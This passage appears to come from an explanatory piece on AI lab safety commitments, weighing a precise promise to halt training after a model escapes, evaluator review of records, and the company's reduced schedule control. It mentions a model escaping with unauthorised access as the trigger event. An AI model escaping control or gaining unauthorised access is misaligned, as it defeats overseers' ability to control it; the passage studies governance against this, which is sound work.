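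A strict trigger can discourage honesty. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to adopt very burdensome safeguards or pause. The precise promise reduces this temptation because the evaluator can see an escape in the records, but staff could still argue about whether the access was "unauthorised".

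The company also gives up some control over its schedule. It can't restart training until the evaluator agrees, and rivals learn from its announcements when training has stopped. It could keep more freedom by allowing itself exceptions, provided it publishes each one, with its reasons, before restarting.
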